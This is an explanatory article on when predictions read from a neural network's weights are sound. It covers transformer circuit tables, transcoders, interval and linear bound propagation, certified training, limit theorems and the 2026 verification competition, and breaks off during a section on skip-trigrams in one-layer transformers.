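# When readings of a neural network's weights soundly predict what it does at run time

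## What a weight reading is and what makes a prediction sound

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets the weights. After that they stay fixed, and together with an input they determine everything the network computes. People mostly learn what a trained network does by running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. A weight reading is a claim about what the network does, derived from the weights alone, without running the network on any input.

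Researchers in two fields make such claims. Those in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that a person can follow, often by multiplying weight matrices together and interpreting the product. Their readings can be detailed and still be wrong about what happens when the model runs. Researchers in formal verification, which grew out of the study of computer programs, compute limits that a network's output will stay within for every input from a stated set. These limits are never wrong, but they may be too wide to be informative.

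### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the transformer's equations in a form suited to reading weights, and many later papers use its vocabulary.

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every layer adds its output to the stream. The layers usually alternate between two types, attention and MLP. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities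 for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ determine how much each earlier position counts. If $x_i$ is the stream at the present position and $x_j$ the stream at an earlier one (or the same one), the score between them, leaving aside a fixed scaling factor, is

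$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j.$$

A softmax over all the scores for position $i$ yields attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream at position $i$, where $W_V$ is the value matrix and $W_O$ is the output matrix. The four matrices therefore affect the head's output only through two products. The first, $W_Q^T W_K$, is the core of the QK circuit, which scores pairs of positions. The second, $W_O W_V$, is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds when it attends to a position.

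An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Most models also apply LayerNorm, a rescaling step, whenever a layer takes its input from the stream. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets it out, the step turns each entry $v_k$ of a vector into

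$$\gamma_k\,\frac{v_k-m}{s}+\beta_k.$$

Here $m$ is the average of all the entries, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are constants learned in training. Everything except the division by $s$ is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, so an analyst can merge it into the next matrix. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), this leaves one input-dependent number per position, which multiplies every coordinate equally.

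Elhage and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their equations, which is riskier in attention than at the unembedding. At the unembedding, the omitted scaling factor is positive, so it can change the size of a component's contribution to a token's logit but not its sign. In attention, each key has its own factor, so a table of scores that ignores these factors can rank the source tokens in the wrong order.

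### Multiplying along a path

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a later component receives a sum. A matrix applied to a sum acts on each term separately. An analyst can therefore pick one route through the network, multiply the matrices along it, and study the product by itself.

The shortest route is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which skips every layer. Its product $W_U W_E$ is a square table with a column for each possible current token and a row for each possible next token. Each entry is the amount this path adds to the next token's logit. Elhage and colleagues report that the table often captures facts about adjacent words, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A route through an attention head gives two more tables of the same size, one of attention scores between tokens and one of the head's effects on the logits. In a small enough transformer, all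 such routes together make up the whole computation. For any two layers, multiplying the later layer's input matrix by the earlier layer's output matrix gives the virtual weights, which are the strengths of the direct connections between the two.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single table has 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read. Researchers usually look at the largest entries and say what they have in common. Describing what they share is interpretation rather than arithmetic.

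The multiplication also has to stop at every nonlinear step. MLPs are the main obstacle, because the activation function sits between the two matrices and a single MLP neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. To work around this, researchers train auxiliary networks whose units are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder encodes a vector from inside the model as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Each place in the list is a feature, which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. A transcoder has the same design but predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines it, so it can replace the MLP in the model, which a sparse autoencoder cannot do.

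Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed what this buys. Every transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which measures how strongly the feature is present, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder scales by that strength and adds to its output. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $k$ in a later layer is then

$$z_i(x)\,\bigl(f_{dec}^{\,i}\cdot f_{enc}^{\,k}\bigr).$$

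The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the input $x$, so finding it requires running the model. The dot product in brackets is a virtual weight, which is the same for every input. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings also gives a table of scores, one for each vocabulary entry. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model often used as a test case, the highest-scoring entries were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*. Dunefsky and colleagues concluded from this list that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames.

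Such tables describe the transcoder, and the model only as far as the transcoder imitates it. Model size is less of a barrier than it was. Dunefsky and colleagues worked with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, while *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses transcoders for models of up to 27 billion.

### What running the model leaves open

Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that the Polish-surname feature switches on some later feature. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that in other sentences an English-surname feature might switch on the later feature just as well, or the Polish one might fire with no effect. Testing more sentences helps, but no experiment can cover them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*,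 make the same point about ordinary testing of networks. A finite set of test inputs guarantees nothing about the rest, which may include inputs that are common in real use.

A network's weights are the same whatever the input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. A programmer can often see from source code that a function never returns a negative number, without running it. If the same were possible for a neural network, the conclusion would cover untested inputs, including those designed to cause trouble.

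A confident weight reading is easy to produce, and language models now attempt such readings themselves. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters and one on English. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the attention head that measurement showed to copy tokens, but it also named English as the training language, which was right for only one of the three networks. Both answers came from the same weights, and their form doesn't show which is reliable. Telling them apart requires a standard for what a prediction has to get right.

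### Sound, unsound and loose

Let $f$ be the network, or any quantity inside it that one could measure, and let $S$ be a set of inputs. A prediction is a set $P$ of values that $f$ might take. The prediction is sound for $S$ if

$$f(x)\in P \quad\text{for every } x\in S.$$

The set $P$ must contain every real behaviour on $S$, but it may also contain values that never occur. Such a set is called an over-approximation.

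A prediction is unsound if it excludes something the network does at run time. A sound prediction is loose if it also allows much that the network never does, and tight if it allows little beyond the network's actual behaviour.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Take a transformer without LayerNorm, let $S$ be all sequences that end in "Barack", and ask whether "Obama" always gets a higher logit than "Smith". The table for the direct path puts "Obama" ahead by exactly 4. The attention heads and MLPs also contribute to the gap, and suppose that over all of $S$ they add something between −2 and 1. The real gap then ranges from 2 to 5, although the analyst does not know this. Three analysts treat the other components differently:

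| What the analyst takes the other components to add | Predicted gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | exactly 4 | Unsound |
| Between −3 and 3 | 1 to 7 | Sound, and "Obama" always wins |
| Between −10 and 10 | −6 to 14 | Sound, and the question stays open |

The prediction of −6 to 14 is true but useless, because it includes negative gaps and so can't rule out that "Smith" sometimes wins. Whether a prediction is too loose depends on the question. The interval from 1 to 7 is tight enough to show who wins, but not to show that the gap always exceeds 1.5. Vacuous bounds are so loose that they would be true of any network, such as a proof that a model's accuracy is at least 0%.

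The analyst who ignored the other components correctly predicted that "Obama" always wins, but the analyst's reasoning doesn't justify that prediction. If the heads and MLPs had added −5 in some context, the analyst would have made the same prediction from the same table and been wrong. Much weight reading in practice has this form, where whether the prediction is correct depends on components the analyst never examined.

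Patrick Cousot, a founder of the theory of program analysis, draws the same distinction for programs in *Abstract Interpretation*. An unsound method can pass an incorrect program as correct. An incomplete method, which leaves out something relevant to the question, can raise a false alarm about a correct program. Ordinary debugging is unsound by this standard because it leaves out some executions. Running a language model on ten thousand sentences and reporting the range of gaps is unsound for the same reason, even when the range happens to be right.

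### Which inputs the claim covers

Soundness means nothing until somebody says what $S$ is. Three choices come up again and again in work on neural networks.

The most demanding set of inputs is all token sequences up to the model's maximum length. This set is finite but very large, and nearly all of it is gibberish. A bound over it must hold even for strings that no person would type, and that alone often makes the bound loose.

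Interpretability researchers more often have the training distribution in mind, meaning text like the model's training data, weighted by how common it is. Turner, Wu and Batson, for example, estimate how much each virtual weight affects a model's output by averaging over roughly 537 million tokens of its training corpus. We can learn from such an average which connections matter in ordinary use, but little about a prompt unlike anything in the corpus.

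Verification researchers tend to work with a small neighbourhood of one input. Singh and colleagues give the example of proving that a network which correctly classifies a photograph as a car also does so for every rotation of the photograph within a few degrees. For text, the neighbourhood may consist of sentences with a few characters or words changed. It may also consist of all vectors within a short distance of the sentence's embeddings, including points that correspond to no token. The set around one input can be infinite, and so too large to test exhaustively, yet a proof for one sentence gives no information about the next. Singh and colleagues would prefer global properties for this reason, but they add that such properties are hard even to write down for images and language, where the individual inputs to the network have no clear meaning.

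A sound bound for a set of inputs also holds for every subset, so a bound proved for all sequences applies to the training text and to any single prompt. An average over the set may not hold for a subset. For example, "Obama" could score higher than "Smith" in 99% of cases across a corpus but lower every time in one kind of document.

### Identities, bounds and statistical predictions

Claims from weights also differ in what backs them.

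An exact identity follows from algebra. For example, in a transformer without LayerNorm, the direct path adds exactly the corresponding entry of $W_U W_E$ to the logit, whatever else is in the context. This prediction about the direct path is sound for all sequences and as tight as possible, because $P$ contains a single value. But it covers only one term of the sum that makes up the logit, and people nearly always ask about the whole sum. An entry in a QK table is similarly limited because it is a score, and the resulting attention weight also depends, through the softmax, on the scores of all the other tokens in the context.

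A sound bound gives a range and a proof that the true value lies in it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered the weights of small transformers and, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Accuracy is an average over inputs, but a claim about an average need not be statistical, and here the proof guarantees that the true accuracy is no lower than the bound.

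A statistical prediction describes what happens usually, or for most components in a collection, and it can fail in any single case. The conclusion about Polish surnames is statistical because "generally fires on" claims more than the exact scores behind it establish. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that a connection in the weights is meaningful only if it is a statistical outlier, such as a token in GPT-2 whose score is more than four standard deviations from the mean. They warn that weights alone can mislead, because many features respond to context and have no fixed list of tokens. They therefore run each candidate token through the model and drop those that fail to activate the feature. This check makes the method more reliable, but the final description no longer comes from weights alone.

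Most real arguments mix these ingredients, and the conclusion is only as strong as the weakest one. The exact 4 from the direct path, combined with a proven range for everything else, gives a sound bound on the whole gap. If we have only observed that everything else is usually small, the prediction is statistical. A sound bound therefore depends on whether anyone can prove that range in a network with millions of nonlinear steps.

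### Computing with sets

The standard tool for this is abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot (1977) presented as a unified way to analyse computer programs without running them. It carries out the computation on sets of values instead of single values. At each step, the set must contain every value that could occur, though it may also contain some that could not.

Arbitrary sets are too unwieldy to store, so the analyst chooses a family of simple descriptions. An abstraction function $\alpha$ replaces a set $C$ of real values by a description, and a second function $\gamma$ recovers the set of all values that fit the description. The abstraction is sound if

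$$C\subseteq\gamma(\alpha(C)),$$

so that everything in the original set still fits. Each operation $F$ in the network then needs a counterpart $F^\#$ that works on descriptions, with the requirement that $F(\gamma(D))\subseteq\gamma(F^\#(D))$ for every description $D$. In words, take anything that fits the description, apply the real operation, and the result must fit the new description.

This requirement lets the method go through a deep network one layer at a time. If a description covers every value that can enter a layer, the new description covers every value that can leave it and enter the next. By the last layer, the description covers every possible output.

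Singh and colleagues illustrate this loss of precision with two neurons. Suppose the pair can take only two combinations of values, (0, 1) and (3, −9). The simplest kind of description records the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately, which gives 0 to 3 for the first and −9 to 1 for the second. Both real combinations fit these ranges, but so does (1, 0), which never occurs, because the description doesn't record that the second neuron is low exactly when the first is high. If the next layer adds the two neurons, the real results are 1 and −6, while the description allows anything from −9 to 4. This range is still sound, but the description of the following layer must allow for all the impossible values too, and the excess can grow with depth.

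More elaborate descriptions keep some of the relations between neurons, giving tighter results but taking more computation. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) lists DeepPoly and CROWN among those designed for neural networks, and both use linear constraints to keep these relations. Singh and colleagues report that specialised descriptions now scale to networks with up to a million neurons, or with more than a hundred layers.

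No choice of description removes the problem entirely. Cousot notes that an automatic tool for proving things about arbitrary programs must sometimes run forever, miss an error or raise a false alarm, because the general problem is undecidable. Ordinary ReLU networks are more tractable because they contain no loops, but checking their robustness exactly is still NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical verifiers can raise false alarms. They return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown", and "unknown" may mean only that the description was too loose to prove a property that holds.

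## Interval bounds on a small ReLU network

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$y=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2),\qquad x_1,x_2\in[-1,1].$$

This network is small enough that we can find the range of $y$ by hand. Checking the possible signs of the two sums shows that $y=x_1+\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$. So $y$ ranges from 0 to 2, and it equals 2 everywhere along the edge $x_1=1$. We can then measure how much each bounding method adds to this true range.

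### The interval rules

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is abstract interpretation with the simplest kind of description, a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre and a radius when it passes through an affine layer $Wx+b$. If the inputs have centre $\mu$ and radius $r$, the outputs have

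$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For a ReLU whose input lies between $l$ and $u$, the output lies between $\mathrm{relu}(l)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(u)$.

Both rules are sound, so any chain of them is too. The input can be written as $x=\mu+d$ with $|d_j|\le r_j$. Output $i$ then differs from its centre by $\sum_j W_{ij}d_j$, whose absolute value is at most $\sum_j|W_{ij}|r_j$, which is $r'_i$. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so $l\le z\le u$ implies $\mathrm{relu}(l)\le\mathrm{relu}(z)\le\mathrm{relu}(u)$.

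In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. Both sums then have centre 0 and radius $1+1=2$, so they lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and adding the two gives a range of 0 to 4. Computing these bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the upper bound of 4 is double the true maximum of 2.

### Lost correlations

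Each neuron's interval is exact. The first sum reaches 2 at $x=(1,1)$, and the second reaches 2 at $x=(1,-1)$. But these maxima need opposite values of $x_2$, and the box does not capture this, so the final addition combines two values that never occur together. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a starker example. The expression $x-x$ is always 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns the interval $[-1,1]$.

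Removing the ReLUs from the example shows where the error arises. The output becomes $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. Multiplying the two weight matrices gives the row $(2,0)$, in which $x_2$ has cancelled. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, gets $(2,2)$, and returns −4 to 4. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove the general version for networks made only of linear layers. If every input has radius $\epsilon$, the true radius and the IBP radius of the outputs are

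$$\bigl|W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\bigr|\,\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad |W^{(L)}|\cdots|W^{(1)}|\,\epsilon.$$

A weight reading that multiplies matrices along a path keeps the cancellations that intervals discard, but the multiplication can't continue through a ReLU unless we know the sign of the ReLU's input. Verifiers also use this multiplication where possible. For example, to compare two logits, Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the last weight matrix instead of bounding each logit and subtracting the intervals.

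The loss compounds with depth. Suppose every layer of a linear network computes the same sum and difference as the example's first layer. Every two layers together double each input, so the true radius doubles while the interval radius quadruples. After 20 layers, the interval is 1,024 times too wide. For linear networks with random initial weights, Mao and colleagues prove that tightness falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width, and find that the theory carries over well to ReLU networks.

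### Zonotopes and linear bounds

To keep some of the information that interval bounds lose, a zonotope represents every neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, the inputs can serve as the unknowns, so the zonotope exactly represents the two sums, $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$.

A ReLU does not, so the method encloses it between two parallel lines. For $z$ between −2 and 2,

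$$\tfrac12 z\;\le\;\mathrm{relu}(z)\;\le\;\tfrac12 z+1.$$

A new unknown $e_i$, again between −1 and 1, records where in this band the neuron's output lies. Adding the two neurons gives

$$y=x_1+1+\tfrac12(e_1+e_2),$$

which lies between −1 and 3. The input $x_2$ has cancelled, and the upper bound has dropped from 4 to 3. The lower bound, however, is worse than the 0 that plain intervals gave. In terms of cost, each ReLU whose input can have either sign adds an unknown that all later layers must carry.

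The CROWN family drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, note that CROWN and DeepPoly are mathematically the same method. For a ReLU whose input runs from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the method uses

$$\lambda z\;\le\;\mathrm{relu}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

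With $l=-2$ and $u=2$, the upper line is $(z+2)/2$. Hence

$$y\;\le\;\frac{z_1+2}{2}+\frac{z_2+2}{2}=x_1+2\;\le\;3.$$

For the lower bound, $\lambda=0$ gives 0, which is exact, while $\lambda=1$ gives $2x_1$ and therefore a bound of −2. Every slope in the permitted range gives a sound bound, so a program can search for slopes that give tighter bounds without risking a false one. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

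In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output, using lines to write each layer in terms of the one before it, until only a linear function of the inputs remains. The lines at each ReLU depend on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN must first bound that ReLU's input, usually by the same backward substitution. It therefore takes considerably more computation than IBP, especially in networks with millions of neurons. Softmax and LayerNorm also need their own lines.

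The bounds $\mathrm{relu}(z)\ge0$ and $\mathrm{relu}(z)\ge z$, together with the upper line, form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. Finding the best bound from all the triangles requires solving a linear program, and in the example the result is still 3. At $x=(1,0)$ both sums equal 1, so both neurons output 1, but each triangle also allows an output of 1.5.

### Splitting into cases

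The signs of the two sums divide the input square into four regions, and the network is linear in each. If both sums are positive, $y=2x_1$. If only the first is positive, $y=x_1+x_2$, and if only the second is, $y=x_1-x_2$. If neither is positive, $y=0$. Checking these cases shows that the exact maximum is 2.

With $n$ ReLUs of uncertain sign, there may be $2^n$ cases. Exact solvers try to avoid listing them all, usually by passing the problem to a general-purpose solver for logical formulas or mixed-integer programs, but their running time is exponential in the worst case. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites Reluplex, an early solver that could take several hours on a network of just 300 neurons to find how far one input can move before its classification changes.

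Branch and bound starts with a bound that is quick to compute and splits only where that bound fails. In the example, the linear bound is enough to prove $y\le3$, but proving $y\le2$ requires a split on the sign of $x_1+x_2$. Where this sum is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and intervals bound the second by 2, which proves the property for that half. Only the other half needs a second split, so three cases suffice instead of four. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that with enough time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, but the time needed is hard to predict.

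### Training a network to be easy to bound

Interval bounds depend on the network's weights as well as on the function it computes. Adding one more ReLU to the example, so that it outputs $2-\mathrm{relu}(2-y)$, doesn't change the output on the square, because $y$ never exceeds 2 there. The interval for $y$ is still 0 to 4, but $2-y$ lies between −2 and 2, its ReLU between 0 and 2, and the final output between 0 and 2, so the interval bound is now exact. It may still be loose on smaller boxes. For $x_1$ between −1 and 0, intervals give an upper bound of 2, although the true maximum is 1.

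Certified training uses gradient descent to find weights with tight bounds. In Gowal and colleagues' version, IBP bounds the logits for every image whose pixels each differ from a training image's by at most $\epsilon$. The worst case combines the lower bound on the correct class's logit with the upper bound on every other logit. The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on these worst-case logits. Training starts with $\epsilon=0$ and raises it gradually, because applying the full penalty from the start makes training unstable.

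Training with IBP lowers a network's accuracy. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that for two linear layers, IBP is exact on every box only if all routes from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. In most cases, a designer can then choose the signs of only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ entries in the product of the two matrices. IBP training pushes networks close to this condition, which makes them easy to bound but restricts what they can compute.

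On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks reach more than 95% accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that no permitted pixel change alters the correct answer. For changes of up to 8/255, Gowal and colleagues' best network had 49.49% ordinary accuracy and 32.04% certified accuracy. A state-of-the-art network that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 has 57.19% and 35.49%, so certified accuracy at this radius has risen by about three and a half points in eight years. Certifying against changes of up to 2/255 reduces accuracy less, with 83.54% ordinary and 66.04% certified accuracy.

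Training with tighter relaxations than intervals tends to give worse results, apparently because the optimisation problem is harder. The best current methods combine IBP with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attack has found to cause large errors. The training loss in these methods is often not a sound bound, but this doesn't affect the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

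### What the limit theorems rule out

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2019 that a suitably chosen ReLU network can keep this loss of accuracy arbitrarily small, even with plain interval bounds. For any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a ReLU network that approximates $f$ to within $\delta$ and whose interval bounds, on every box in the region, are within $\delta$ of the true minimum and maximum of $f$ there. Their construction cuts $f$ into thin horizontal slices and clips each one with a ReLU, as the extra neuron clipped $y$ above, which limits how far the intervals can overshoot.

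The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it. It also doesn't establish how tight the intervals are for an already trained network, which is the case that matters for weight readings. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) credits *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) with the result that converting such a network into an easily bounded one is NP-hard in general. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extended the existence result to networks that compute with rounded numbers, as real hardware does.

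Mirman and colleagues' own theorem is an impossibility result. It concerns three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, labelled negative, positive and negative. No ReLU network of any size lets IBP prove the right sign on every interval of radius less than 1 around each point. The neighbouring regions meet at −1 and 1, so a network that classifies them correctly must output 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues prove that when a network has the same output at two points, the interval IBP computes for some box strictly between them includes that output. Here that output is 0 and the box lies inside the positive region, so IBP can't prove that the network's output there is positive.

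This impossibility depends on the regions touching. If we shrink each radius to 0.99, Baader, Mirman and Vechev's theorem guarantees that there is a network IBP can certify. Mirman and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain the accuracy gap in certified training, but that seems doubtful for real images, because the small regions around them need not touch. Their second theorem doesn't require touching regions, although it only covers networks with one hidden layer. At radius 0.5, nine points with alternating labels, spaced 2 apart, are already too many for IBP to certify in any such network. Some one-hidden-layer networks do classify those regions correctly, so the failure lies in the bounding method.

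Salman and colleagues' barrier applies to a wider class of methods, those that relax each activation function separately to a convex region. This class includes zonotopes and CROWN, and for ReLU networks none of its methods can give tighter bounds than the triangle. In the running example the barrier is 3. To test its practical effect, they spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the triangle problem exactly for image classifiers. The radius within which they could prove robustness was only slightly larger than a faster method already gave. Attacks succeeded only at radii 1.5 to 5 times larger, which leaves a wide range of radii where robustness is neither proved nor disproved.

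Methods outside this class can give tighter bounds. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops one that relaxes a neuron as a function of all its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. On the example's square, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)\le 1+x_2$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)\le 1-x_2$. Adding these inequalities gives $y\le2$, the exact maximum, without any splitting.

Convex descriptions can still be inexact even when they cover many neurons at once. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no ReLU network computing the larger of two numbers has exact triangle bounds on every box. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show that a method that finds the smallest convex region for an entire layer jointly can still have arbitrarily large error on some networks. The values that leave a layer may form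 a non-convex set, and filling in the gaps adds points that never occur. If a later layer has its extreme value at one of those points, the bound is off by the difference between that value and the true extreme. Mao and colleagues also show that exact bounds become possible again after adding suitable neurons or dividing the input region into convex pieces, as branch and bound does.

### Verification in 2026

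The yearly VNN-COMP competition runs verification tools on shared problems under time limits. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in July 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT, a tool based on zonotopes, came third with 2,679.

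The competition also included a simple baseline, SuperSimple, that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN with and without optimised slopes, but never splits. It produced 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Part of the gap comes from the choice of problems, because the α,β-CROWN team contributed three of the image sets and had removed the cases that basic CROWN could prove. Still, this version of linear bounds alone could not prove most of what the winner proved.

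The networks and properties vary enormously:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Inputs that one property covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The entire bounded state space |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | A box around the embeddings of one sentence's variants |
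| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | One image, with pixel changes up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | One image, with changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The properties checked on the largest networks are therefore very local. In another problem set, on recognising objects from a moving camera, the permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Properties of the whole input space appear only for networks with a handful of inputs, like the running example. The vision transformers have two or three layers and replace LayerNorm with batch normalisation, whose scaling is fixed after training. The sentence classifiers are small networks that take embeddings already computed by a language model, so the proofs don't cover the language model itself.

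Time still limits verification, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. The contributor of one problem set ran α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each and up to 1,000 seconds per image. The tool left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided, including 14.33% of the cases for one network. Researchers have nonetheless begun to use it for interpretability. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses it to prove that parts of vision networks agree with the whole network.

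A sound method also needs a correct implementation. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs in floating point, so the two can disagree near the boundary of a property. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, and the organisers now check counterexamples in a fixed software environment. They eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

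## Token tables read from a one-layer attention-only transformer

In the ReLU example, multiplying the weight matrices worked only as far as the first ReLU. A transformer with one attention layer and no MLP has no ReLUs. Its only nonlinear step before the logits is the softmax that produces the attention weights, and everything else multiplies out into tables indexed by tokens.

### The path expansion

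Let $t_i$ be the vector with a 1 in the vocabulary place of token $i$ and 0 elsewhere, so that the residual stream at position $i$ starts as $W_E t_i$. Each head $h$ adds $\sum_j A^h_{ij}W_O^hW_V^hW_E\,t_j$. Multiplying the sum by $W_U$ gives

$$\text{logits}_i=(W_UW_E)\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\,(W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_E)\,t_j.$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because it turns a product of layers into a sum with one term for each route from input to output. The matrix product in the second term is the head's OV table. The attention weights are the softmax of scores from its QK table. With the fixed scaling factor absorbed into $W_Q^h$, these scores are

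$$s^h_{ij}=t_i^T\,(W_E^TW_Q^{hT}W_K^hW_E)\,t_j.$$

In a model with no layers, the direct path is the whole model. Its output depends only on the current token, so its best possible prediction matches the log-probability of each next token given the current one, which makes $W_UW_E$ a table of bigram statistics. When the model has attention heads, they predict some of the same pairs, and the direct path supplies the rest of the prediction. An entry of 4 for "Barack" and "Obama" then no longer estimates how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

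The expansion is an exact identity under certain conditions:

- There is only one attention layer, so every head takes the bare embeddings as its input.
- No MLP stands between the heads and the unembedding.
- The calculation accounts for normalisation. A LayerNorm before the attention layer does little harm here, because its input is a fixed embedding and its scale can go into the table token by token. The scale of a final LayerNorm depends on the whole context.
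- The calculation includes position. In Elhage and colleagues' models, position vectors affect only the queries and keys, so each score has four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The other tables stay as they are. In models that add position vectors to the stream itself, the direct path and the OV circuits gain position terms too.

Elhage and colleagues leave the position terms out of their equations, although a few heads in their one-layer models depend mainly on position. One of these heads attends to the current or previous token, whatever the tokens are.

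"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests imagining two runs of the model to separate what is linear from what is not. The first run records every attention weight. The second keeps those weights frozen, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. Given a complete prompt, we could also compute the attention weights from the QK tables and get the exact output, but that amounts to running the model. A weight reading is more ambitious because it uses a few table entries to draw a conclusion about every prompt that contains certain tokens.

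### Skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues draw conclusions about skip-trigrams, which are three-token patterns of the form [source] … [destination][out]. The destination is the present token, the source occurs somewhere earlier, and the out token is a candidate for what comes next. To find some, they pick a source token and look up which destinations have the largest QK scores with it and which outputs its OV entries raise most. For the source "perfect", one head's top destinations are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides", and its top outputs are "perfect", "super", "absolute" and "pure". The head seems to have learned that if a text has called something perfect, a word like "is" may well introduce the same praise again.

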